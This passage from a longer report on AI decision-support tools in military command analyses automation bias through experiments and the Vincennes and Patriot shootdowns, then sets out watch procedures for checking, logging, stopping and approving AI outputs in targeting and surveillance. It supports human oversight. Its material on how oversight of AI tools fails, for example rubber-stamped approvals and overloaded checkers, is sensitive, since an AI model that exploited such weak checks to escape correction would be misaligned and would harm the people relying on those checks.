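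Neither of the 2026 experiments compares "teammate" with "tool", and imagined mistakes at a bank are very different from mistakes in a military chain of command. Research with "teaming" in its title may not involve a team. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 papers chosen to cover a wide range of settings. Of the 27 that studied one person with an AI, 14 used the language of teams or collaboration. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output. A project that relies on such research should check whether each study involved a team and who could see the output, because an alert on one operator's screen can lead to a very different conversation from one on the whole room's display.

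### Teammate, staff officer or starting point

Armed forces use several comparisons for these systems, and each suggests different expectations. Colonel Ohlund of the DASH experiments told SIGNAL Media that future leaders may want to limit the role of the "human machine teammate" in ethical and moral decisions. Barton and Chuprevich (2022), two US Marine Corps majors, develop the teammate idea at length in their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate*. They model how AI might have improved communication in disasters such as the USS Vincennes' shooting down of an Iranian airliner, and warn that people and AI will not be compatible "out of the box".

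Comparing the AI to a teammate rightly recognises that many problems in a command centre arise between people, and that software can make them better or worse. But the comparison also suggests that the software will notice when it can't handle a situation and alert its users. The thesis opens with two cases in which warning systems confidently reported attacks that weren't happening. In 1960, a system in Greenland reported incoming Soviet missiles with a supposed accuracy of 99.9% when it was tracking the rising moon. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles and reported them with complete certainty. People prevented a catastrophe by considering the context. Both systems long predate today's AI, but software can still flag an unfamiliar situation only if its developers have given it some way to detect one, and even then it may miss it.

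Ohlund also describes an arrangement that resembles a commander with a staff. The computer makes all the recommendations, sorts them and puts them in order, and a person makes the final decisions. Ohlund calls this "human-on-the-loop". Elsewhere the phrase often means that a system acts unless someone stops it, so a buyer should ask which meaning a supplier intends.

Comparing the software to a staff officer distinguishes preparing a decision from having the authority to make it. Commanders also know how to question a staff. But a good staff officer has heard the commander's guidance, understands some of what it left out, and can explain why they dropped an option. The officer will also usually report missing information, such as when a unit never answered the phone. People may assume too much about software that produces a good plan. Johnson and Vera cite Rodney Brooks's warning that people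 see a machine perform a task and credit it with the competence of a person who could do the same. An officer who can write a sound air plan also knows to check for cloud, but one of the DASH-2 tools failed to take cloud into account.

A more modest comparison is to a starting point. The DASH-3 participant who called some outputs "about 80% solutions" was close to this view. It rightly leads people to expect unfinished work that they will have to edit, but it also leads them to expect, wrongly, that the missing 20% will be easy to see. A planner can spend an hour improving a plan's timings without noticing that the plan relies on a ship's broken launch cells. Someone who starts from a draft may also never consider an approach that the draft left out.

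The safest name for a tool probably states its job and its main limitation. "The ship detector, which only works in daylight" is clumsy, but it doesn't suggest abilities that the software lacks.

### The Intelligent Ship

The UK's Intelligent Ship project tried designing software agents as team members from the start. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the defence ministry, funded it in three phases, and *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (Tate and Cooke, 2024) reviewed the lessons. The project aimed to improve decisions and deliberately did not try to show that a ship could sail with a smaller crew.

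In the first phase, companies built agents for different naval functions. The project's agents included one for navigation, one for power and marine systems, and one for analysing how the ship could withstand and recover from damage. The second phase connected the agents, and Dstl's military advisers worked with them in a simulated naval scenario. The third phase produced a design for an air-defence team based on the functions it had to perform, without assuming the Royal Navy's existing ranks and roles.

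Connecting the agents revealed useful combinations. A forecast of what the ship could still do after damage could limit the options other agents proposed. A course could both avoid collisions and give a weapon a clear line of sight, if the ship had enough power.

It also meant that agents could disagree, so the project developed an "arbitrator", another agent that chooses between conflicting courses of action. The designers then saw uses for arbitrators at several levels, and possibly for a senior one to manage the rest. They also proposed a manager, itself a "teammate", to distribute tasks between people and agents. Klein and colleagues had warned that the effort of coordination can easily get out of hand, and this project needed additional software to coordinate its agents.

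An arbitrator can also hide disagreements between agents that the crew would want to know about. If two navigation agents recommend opposite turns, the choice may be close, or one agent may have bad data. Explainable arbitration was a goal of the project, and a display could help by showing the rejected option beside the chosen one.

Tate and Cooke call it "potentially dangerous" to treat the agents as human, although they think operators must learn an agent's limitations and come to trust it as they would a new colleague. The second-phase evaluation was qualitative, and none of the experiments used realistic data, so the project can't show whether a team of agents works better than a set of simpler tools.

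One of its most practical findings was that when an agent produced no course of action, operators did not know whether it had failed to find one or was still calculating. This affected both their trust in the system and their understanding of the situation. A line on the screen reading "still calculating" or "no solution found" would have removed the uncertainty.

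## When operators trust the tool too much or too little

A watchstander can act on a tool's output, check it first or ignore it, and any of these can be a mistake. Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. Routing a helicopter through airspace that the tool wrongly shows as clear is an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when a boat drifts towards a naval pier and nobody looks because the harbour display hasn't flagged it. Algorithm aversion can lead a planner who had two false fuel warnings last week to dismiss a correct one today.

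A single bad outcome doesn't prove that a crew trusted the tool too much or too little. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and there is no time to check, following it is sensible, even though the crew will occasionally be wrong. Following the tool becomes automation bias when the crew relies on it more than its record justifies, or follows it despite contrary evidence on the next screen.

Making a crew less prone to one error may make the other worse. Suppose a tool contradicts the crew's own judgement 100 times and is right in 80 of those cases:

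| The crew | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 90% of all advice | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Follows 60% of all advice | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Follows 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 8 | 8 | 16 |

A lecture on the dangers of AI may move a crew from trusting the tool too much to trusting it too little. That could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice kills people and rejecting right advice only causes delay. To follow the right advice and reject the wrong, the crew needs some way to tell them apart, which usually means information from outside the tool.

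### The West Point experiment

Few researchers have tested for these errors in military personnel. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants used the wing taper, wing tips and tail of an aircraft in a picture to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds, and the last five were harder.

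After giving an answer, participants usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing. The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

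| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages for following wrong advice are low partly because they include trials where the advice was correct, about half of the total, in which nobody could make that mistake. The study's regression, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and participants' background in AI and attitudes towards it, uses only the trials with wrong advice. It gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Most of the increase comes from leaving out the trials with correct advice, since the unadjusted rates for the remaining trials are 7.8% for cadets (20 of about 258) and 18% for civilians (143 of about 796).

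The 45% figure is more doubtful because it probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although the paper describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, which is close to the 516 in the table. If agreements are included, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", received the advice "friendly" and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

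This would explain why the rate is so high. If the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 "rejections" would be 89% of them. That is hard to believe, because the cadets had scored 77% in practice and so often needed no correction. The figures therefore don't show that either group rejected nearly half of the correct advice it received, or that the groups were equally averse. Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing automation bias doesn't automatically reduce aversion. The arithmetic in the first table supports this, but their experiment is weak evidence for it.

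The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and relying more on a tested adviser is a good habit if the description is true. In the experiment, though, the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were responding to the description rather than to any difference in accuracy.

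Because the advice was right only about half the time, participants who could do the task themselves did best by mostly ignoring it. Stubborn cadets would therefore have scored well, but the same stubbornness would hurt performance on a watch floor with a tool that is right 95% of the time.

The two groups differed in other ways too. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets scored 77%. The regression adjusts for this, but people who can do a task generally need less advice. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but they accept that the later date explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. So the experiment can't show that a West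 Point education caused the difference.

The cadets were students taking one course, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Each worked alone, with no radio traffic. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which an operator misses something the tool didn't flag, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Such errors may be more common on a watch floor, since a tool that monitors 10,000 vessel tracks leaves nearly all of them unflagged.

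### Earlier evidence on who trusts AI

The civilian results come from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

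This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make a crew more confident without making it better at spotting errors. But the study compared people who already differed in what they knew and did not test the effect of teaching them. In the West Point regression, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It was a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge imaginary systems with varying features so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. According to Lushenko's *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, the experiment varied nine attributes, including how forces use the technology, for what outcome and with what oversight. Lushenko found that officers' trust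 in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

So a commander may accept a tool under one oversight arrangement and resist it under another. But the experiment measured what officers say they would trust, and someone who expresses careful, conditional trust in a survey may still accept whatever the screen shows on a busy night.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

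On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing some 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and combined the tracks with other data. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output.

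The official inquiry contradicts that account. In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, points out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. A person might have worked it out from the data Aegis held. The aircraft had climbed steadily since take-off, and its transponder, the device that answers radio queries with a code, was sending a code of the kind civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can send these codes too, so the code suggested a civilian aircraft but did not prove it.

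The crew made its first mistake with a separate identification display. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, a watchstander selected it and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device kept querying the area around the airport instead of following the aircraft. It showed a military code, possibly from an aircraft still on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The watchstander reported a possible F-14, and another typed "F-14" beside the track on the large shared display.

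Anyone who looked up now saw a colleague's guess next to the system's radar data. One officer did call out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it.

In the last minute, another watchstander repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although their own console showed it climbing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the watchstander might have confused the falling range with altitude, or unconsciously fitted the data to the expected attack. The shared display couldn't show altitude, but the captain's main air-warfare adviser could have checked it on the console directly in front of them. The adviser instead passed the report on unchecked, and later said of the crew, "I had no reason to doubt them."

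The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Throughout that time, the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of its guns had jammed.

Fogarty concluded that if the captain had relied only on the system's data, the ship might not have fired. The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still flying towards the ship and not answering warnings.

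The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains the reported descent differently. In this account, the captain asked about the airliner using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet. He was told that the track was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the jet. The 1988 report lists an aircraft under that number, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, but doesn't connect it with the reports of a descent. If the later account is right, the software's reuse of a track number contributed to the mistake, and the crew misread less than Fogarty believed.

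In either version, nobody on the Vincennes knowingly rejected a correct recommendation, so "algorithm aversion" is a poor description of what happened. The crew formed a belief from one misread signal, and the key people then listened to each other and stopped checking the data.

The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides trusted Aegis too much. He had judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner but, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, did not transmit this assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture.

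### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews operating Patriot, an air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified as missiles. Three airmen died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, including these two. The other nine were successful interceptions of ballistic missiles.

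The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's transponder, received no reply and fired.

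The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began to descend. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery.

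If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if it had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the British board found that they had complied with the rules of engagement. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

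On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had misidentified the jet as a missile, according to the NBC News report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Batteries with the same classification rules may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Soldiers also broke launch procedures, although the public summary did not explain how. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

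The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the software misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alerts and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alerts would be false. A crew that trained mainly against incoming missiles would have had little reason to expect so many false alerts.

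Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles, but developers never fully fixed the problem, and the information didn't reach crew training or procedures. Hawley calls what followed automation bias but cautions against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had trained them to do. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish an operator's bias from a procedure that has operators trust software more than its accuracy warrants. If a headquarters mistakes a bad procedure for operator bias, it may retrain the crew and leave the procedure in place.

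An instruction to trust the system might have saved Flight 655, but the same instruction contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. No general rule about how much to trust software would have worked in both cases. The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes needed to check one number on a console, while the Patriot crew needed a source of information they didn't have.

### Why a more accurate tool may get less scrutiny

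Hawley traces the Patriot crews' culture of unquestioning trust in the system partly to its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, describes a similar pattern in experiments, where people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

People check a reliable tool less partly because they seldom find an error. If a tool produces ten outputs a shift and is right 90% of the time, a watchstander who checks them all finds about one error per shift. At 99%, the watchstander finds about one error in ten shifts and may reasonably decide to spend the time on something else. People also get less practice at recognising errors.

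When a tool becomes more accurate but the crew checks it less, more errors can get through unless the gain in accuracy is large enough to make up for the lost checking. If a tool is right 90% of the time and the crew catches 80% of its errors, 2% of outputs (10% × 20%) are wrong and get through. If an upgrade raises accuracy to 95% but the crew relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, that figure doubles to 4%. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, it would be below 1% even if the crew caught only one error in ten.

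The remaining errors may also be harder to deal with, because developers tend to fix common faults first, leaving unusual situations that neither the software nor the crew has seen before. After a major upgrade, a project should remeasure how many errors the crew catches, because the figure from the original trial may no longer apply.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and military air defence, and recommends a mix of training, design and processes. Case studies are useful for suggesting remedies, but they can't measure how well those remedies work, and there is little military evidence on that question.

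One popular proposal is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the tool's advice. This should make it harder to adopt the tool's answer without thinking, and it leaves a record of where the person and the tool disagree. The West Point experiment doesn't test this proposal, because the cadets in both groups answered before seeing the advice. They rarely followed wrong advice, but without a comparison group that saw the advice straight away, we can't tell whether answering first helped.

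Having operators commit to an answer before they see the tool's advice could also increase aversion to the tool, since people may defend an answer they have already given. It also takes time. If a tool produces in seconds a plan that takes a crew 19 minutes, having the crew plan first would remove most of the benefit. Committing first seems best suited to short judgements with a clear answer, such as whether a track is military or civilian. A project can test it by having half the crews answer first and half see the advice first, then counting how often each group follows wrong advice and rejects right advice.

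Independent checking has better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective design measures encouraged people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. By contrast, on-screen explanations can increase misplaced trust, as the experiments described earlier also found. Little of this research comes from watch floors, but the Vincennes case shows that a useful check can be quick. Crowe recommended that one of the ship's air-warfare officers confirm important reports, such as a report that an aircraft is descending, especially when the captain is close to firing. Crowe and Fogarty both wanted altitude shown on the shared display.

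A check on the tool helps only if it uses different evidence from the tool's. A second person looking at the same Patriot symbol would probably have read it correctly and still misidentified the Tornado. The Defense Science Board's call for more operator control has the same weakness unless operators also have independent evidence to check the software against. One British recommendation addressed this by proposing that every aircraft test its transponder with a control authority after take-off, so that a fault would be found before the aircraft reached a missile battery.

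The third remedy is to tell operators how accurate the tool has been. The cadets' response to the "extensive testing" label suggests that information about reliability influences behaviour. But they responded to the label even though it was unrelated to accuracy in the experiment, so vague reassurance could do harm. A record such as "right in 47 of 50 cases in clear weather and 12 of 20 in haze" gives an operator a reason to trust the tool in clear weather and check it in haze. The experiment didn't test this kind of feedback. In its practice rounds, participants got feedback on their own performance, not on how often the adviser was right.

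Feedback is also slow when errors are rare. A crew that learns the outcome of 50 outputs a month from a tool that is right 98% of the time will see about one error in that month, and practice with deliberate failures may be the only way to see more. Crews usually get no feedback on missed alerts, because nobody goes back to a track that the tool never flagged. To find these misses, someone has to check a random sample of unflagged tracks. Even if a sample of 300 contains nothing of interest, the tool could still be missing as many as 100 vessels among 10,000 tracks.

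## Dividing the work and writing the watch procedures

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado followed its rules, so telling operators to be careful would not have been enough. A watch floor that adopts an AI tool has to decide in advance who checks the outputs, against which source, and who may refuse them. Otherwise each crew will work this out for itself during the watch, probably differently from the previous crew.

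### Giving each step to software or to a role

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a convenient starting point for dividing the work. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can do none, some or all of the work at each stage, and the amount can differ between stages.

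The tanker whose transponder goes silent near an undersea cable can serve as the example again. One reasonable division of the work would be:

| Stage | Software | Named role |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collects transponder signals | The surface watchstander, who follows shipping, confirms every hour that all receivers are reporting |
| Analysing | Flags any vessel near the cable that stays silent for 30 minutes | The surface watchstander looks for an innocent explanation |
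| Choosing | Lists the available patrol boats with their arrival times | The watch officer makes a request and the duty commander decides |
| Acting | Drafts the order | The watch officer reads the order and sends it |

The last column lists positions rather than names because the people change every shift. It never lists "the crew", because each person could then assume that somebody else had done the step.

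The line between analysing and choosing is less clear than the table suggests. If the software lists alerts in order of urgency and the crew only ever opens the top five, the software has in effect chosen what the crew will ignore, even though the ranking looks like analysis. The procedure should name someone to look through the rest of the list and specify how often.

Parasuraman and his co-authors note that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination demands. People on this floor no longer search for silent ships by hand, but someone now has to check the receivers. In their model, the researchers judge a division of work first by its effects on people: their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The tool's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision come second. On a floor that handles strikes,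 those consequences should probably come first.

Maven sends fire orders to artillery units automatically once a human approves them, so any check has to happen before the approval.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the tool flags the tanker at 02:10. The surface watchstander sees the alert first and has five minutes to open it before it goes to the battle NCO as well. The watchstander then looks at the coastal radar and calls the ship by radio. Both checks are independent of the alert, which the tool based only on transponder signals.

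| Time | Who | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Tool | Tanker silent since 01:40; all receivers reporting; software version |
| 02:13 | Surface watchstander | Radar shows the ship moving at two knots over the cable; no answer by radio |
| 02:19 | Watch officer | Coastguard has no report of trouble; patrol boat requested |
| 02:24 | Duty commander | Boat sent, because the ship is slow, silent and over the cable |

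The watchstander may close the alert alone if an independent source explains it, for example if the ship answers and the radar confirms its position. If the radar is down and the ship doesn't answer, only the watch officer may close it. A low score from the tool is not a sufficient reason to close the alert. Anyone on the floor may question the request for a boat, but only the duty commander, or a deputy named in the procedure, may grant it.

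The number of people needed to reject an AI output should depend on whether wrongly accepting it or wrongly rejecting it would be worse. One analyst's doubt should be enough to hold up a strike nomination. Dismissing a warning of an incoming missile may require a second person's agreement, if there is time to ask for it.

The procedure also has to cover cases where nobody responds, and silence should never count as approval. Here, an alert without a decision after 30 minutes could return to the watch officer.

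### Matching the check to the consequence

If every output needs the same check, the crew will either waste time on summaries or rush the strikes. A watch floor could grade its checks like this:

| Output | Check | Who approves | If there is no time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft summary of messages | Compare the main claims with the messages | The watchstander who sends it | Send it with the label "unchecked" |
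| New label on the common operating picture | Confirm with one independent source | The watchstander for that area | Show it as unconfirmed |
| Ammunition order | Call the units whose stock figures decide the plan | Logistics officer | Use the last confirmed figures and show their age |
| Diversion of a patrol aircraft | Confirm the reason independently, and ask what the aircraft would stop doing | Whoever controls the aircraft | Leave the aircraft where it is, unless lives are at risk |
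| Strike nomination | Identify the target from separate evidence, check the age of the data, the no-strike list and the expected civilian harm, and get legal advice | The commander with authority to strike | Do not strike |

Armed forces already have detailed procedures for the last row. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on identifying and approving targets, which warns that carelessness can kill civilians and have strategic consequences. An AI nomination should enter that process at the beginning, like a tip from any other source, rather than as a finished target awaiting approval.

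AI could also weaken the checks within the targeting process. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that armed forces could use decision support at every stage of targeting, including identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets. If the tool that nominated a building also supplies the evidence for vetting it, the vetting is no longer an independent check. The age of the evidence also needs its own check, because outdated data reportedly contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

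An approval can become outdated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches drones at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the approval still covers each tank. A written approval should therefore state its target, supporting evidence and expiry time.

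### When the tool is faster than its checkers

Suppose a tool produces 60 recommendations an hour, a proper check takes six minutes, and three people do the checking. Each person can complete ten checks an hour, so together they can complete 30. Either half of the recommendations go unchecked or the queue grows by 30 every hour.

If the checkers work through the queue in order, a recommendation that arrives two hours into the shift waits two hours. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 240 are waiting, and a new one would wait eight hours. But the checkers are more likely to speed up. Three checkers have 180 minutes between them each hour, or three minutes for each of the 60 recommendations. The log would then show every recommendation as checked, even though each check got only half the time it needed.

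Checking sixty recommendations an hour, at an average of six minutes each, would keep six people busy without a break. Because recommendations arrive in clumps, six checkers would still fall behind. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and check times that vary widely around the average, the average wait is just under four minutes with seven checkers and about one minute with eight.

Going from three checkers to eight adds five posts. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, and filling five takes 21, before allowing for leave or illness. Few headquarters could find 21 trained people, especially if they bought the tool to save staff.

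Cutting the number of recommendations to 30 an hour would leave three checkers with no slack. At 20 an hour, the same model gives an average wait of less than three minutes. Developers can reach that rate by raising the minimum score for a recommendation, but the tool will then drop some correct ones too. Merging repeated alerts about the same vessel loses much less, so it makes sense to try that first.

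**Triage.** Suppose 45 of the 60 recommendations have minor consequences and need only a one-minute check, while the other 15 get the full six minutes. That makes 135 minutes of work, and the three checkers have 180 minutes between them.

If the tool classifies recommendations as minor or not, any that it wrongly labels minor will also miss the full check that might have caught the mistake. A fixed rule is safer, such as giving a full check to anything that involves a weapon or an aircraft, whatever its score. The crew can test the rule by fully checking three of the 45 minor items each hour, chosen at random, which takes another 15 minutes.

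For most watch floors, merging duplicates and then sorting by consequence looks like the best combination, because neither requires new staff. This combination can't help a targeting cell where all 60 recommendations are strike nominations. The commander there has to slow the tool down or find enough people to check every recommendation. At six minutes a check, the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour would need 100 people checking without a break.

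### What to put in the written procedure

**Permitted use.** CSET recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context a crew may use a decision support system, and prepare the crew to adjust the system's settings as conditions change. For the imaginary ship detector, the entry might read: "Open sea, daylight, ships longer than 30 metres. May prompt a search. May not be the only reason for calling a vessel hostile." The last sentence is meant to keep crews from putting the tool to untested uses. The procedure should also name who may change a setting, because a watchstander who lowers the alert threshold may double the next crew's work.

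The battle NCO already runs the shift handover and can include the tool's status in it. A useful note might read: "The northern receiver has been down since 05:20, so don't rely on alerts from that area. We muted alerts from the fishing ground at 03:00. Eleven recommendations still need checking, two of them about aircraft. The supplier updated the language model at midnight, and nobody has tested it here."

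Without that note, the incoming crew would see no alerts from the fishing ground and might conclude that all was well. The incoming NCO should repeat the faults back, and every serious item in the queue should have a new owner before the previous owner leaves.

At a congressional hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output, and it may be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

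The log therefore has to keep a copy of the inputs as they stood at the time, not just a link to the database. By the time investigators ask why the missile plan relied on ship A, the database may show the correct number of working launch cells, and the plan will look inexplicable. The log also has to record the software version and settings, what the display showed, which source the checker used, and who decided what and why.

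A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require such systems to keep records of target selection data and "logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An optimiser's logic is easy enough to record because it is the rules and values that people entered. A neural network may have no readable logic to save, so the best substitute is to keep everything needed to rerun the same model on the same data.

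Somebody also has to read the logs, and a watch floor may have no one with the skills to do it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, and those teams could do this work.

**Conditions for stopping.** The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A crew needs more specific instructions, such as to stop using the tool if a main data feed fails, the version changes without notice, or the checkers find too many errors.

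The watch procedures should state how many errors are too many. Suppose the trial found that 10% of outputs were wrong, and the rule is to stop the tool if six or more of the last 20 checked outputs are wrong. If the error rate is still 10%, about one batch of 20 in 90 will trigger the rule by chance. If the rate has risen to 30%, nearly 60% of batches will trigger it. A floor that completes 30 checks an hour would get a false stop about every two and a half days, which may be acceptable if the fallback works. The tool should also be stopped at once after any single error that could have killed the wrong people.

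Stopping a tool should be easier than restarting it. Any watchstander might be able to suspend a tool for their own task, but restarting it would require the watch officer and someone who has found the fault. The White House order requires safeguards against a company disabling a system, or materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval. But an office in Washington may know about an update when the night crew does not, so the procedure should specify who tells the crew.

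The **fallback** is the rehearsed way of doing the task without the tool, and it has to work with the people on shift. If a headquarters has cut a cell from 60 people to 20, those 20 can't follow an instruction to "revert to manual procedures" unless they are also told which tasks to drop. The Marine units that now file situation reports through Maven need a blank template, a list of recipients and another way to send the report.

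The crew also needs recent data to work from if the tool fails. The software could save the open alerts and latest positions to a separate computer every 15 minutes, so that the crew loses at most 15 minutes of updates. When the tool is running again, somebody has to enter what happened in the meantime before anyone relies on it. Otherwise it may recommend sending a boat that left an hour ago.

### Whether the approval means anything

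A headquarters could put all of this in writing and still approve whatever the software recommends. Witnesses raised this problem on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, mentions decision support systems as well as autonomous targeting tools.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." As Oliverio reports, she said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. AI has cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and one person may be supervising several systems. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that such speed makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised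 real judgement before a strike.

The approver may depend on AI for more than identifying the target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces bringing AI into decisions about what force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. An approver who confirms that a building is a weapons store, but accepts the software's estimate of who is inside, has checked the target but not the expected harm to civilians.

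The military replies that people make the final decisions. A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use.

That settles the important question of who answers for a mistake, but it doesn't address Mysyshyn's point. A person can be fully responsible for a strike after considering it for only 20 seconds. The better military argument is that the approval comes at the end of a long process. A commander can reasonably approve a target in 20 seconds if analysts and a lawyer have spent the previous day on it.

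That argument is weaker if those people are no longer there. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many planners with different expertise. If software now does much of their work, whoever gives final approval has to catch errors that the planners used to catch.

A watch floor can find out from its own logs whether its approvals involve real control:

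- **Time.** If a check takes six minutes and the typical approval comes 20 seconds after the recommendation appears, nobody checked it at that stage. The log should then show who checked it earlier.
- **Information.** The approver, or someone reporting to them, should have opened a source that the tool did not use.
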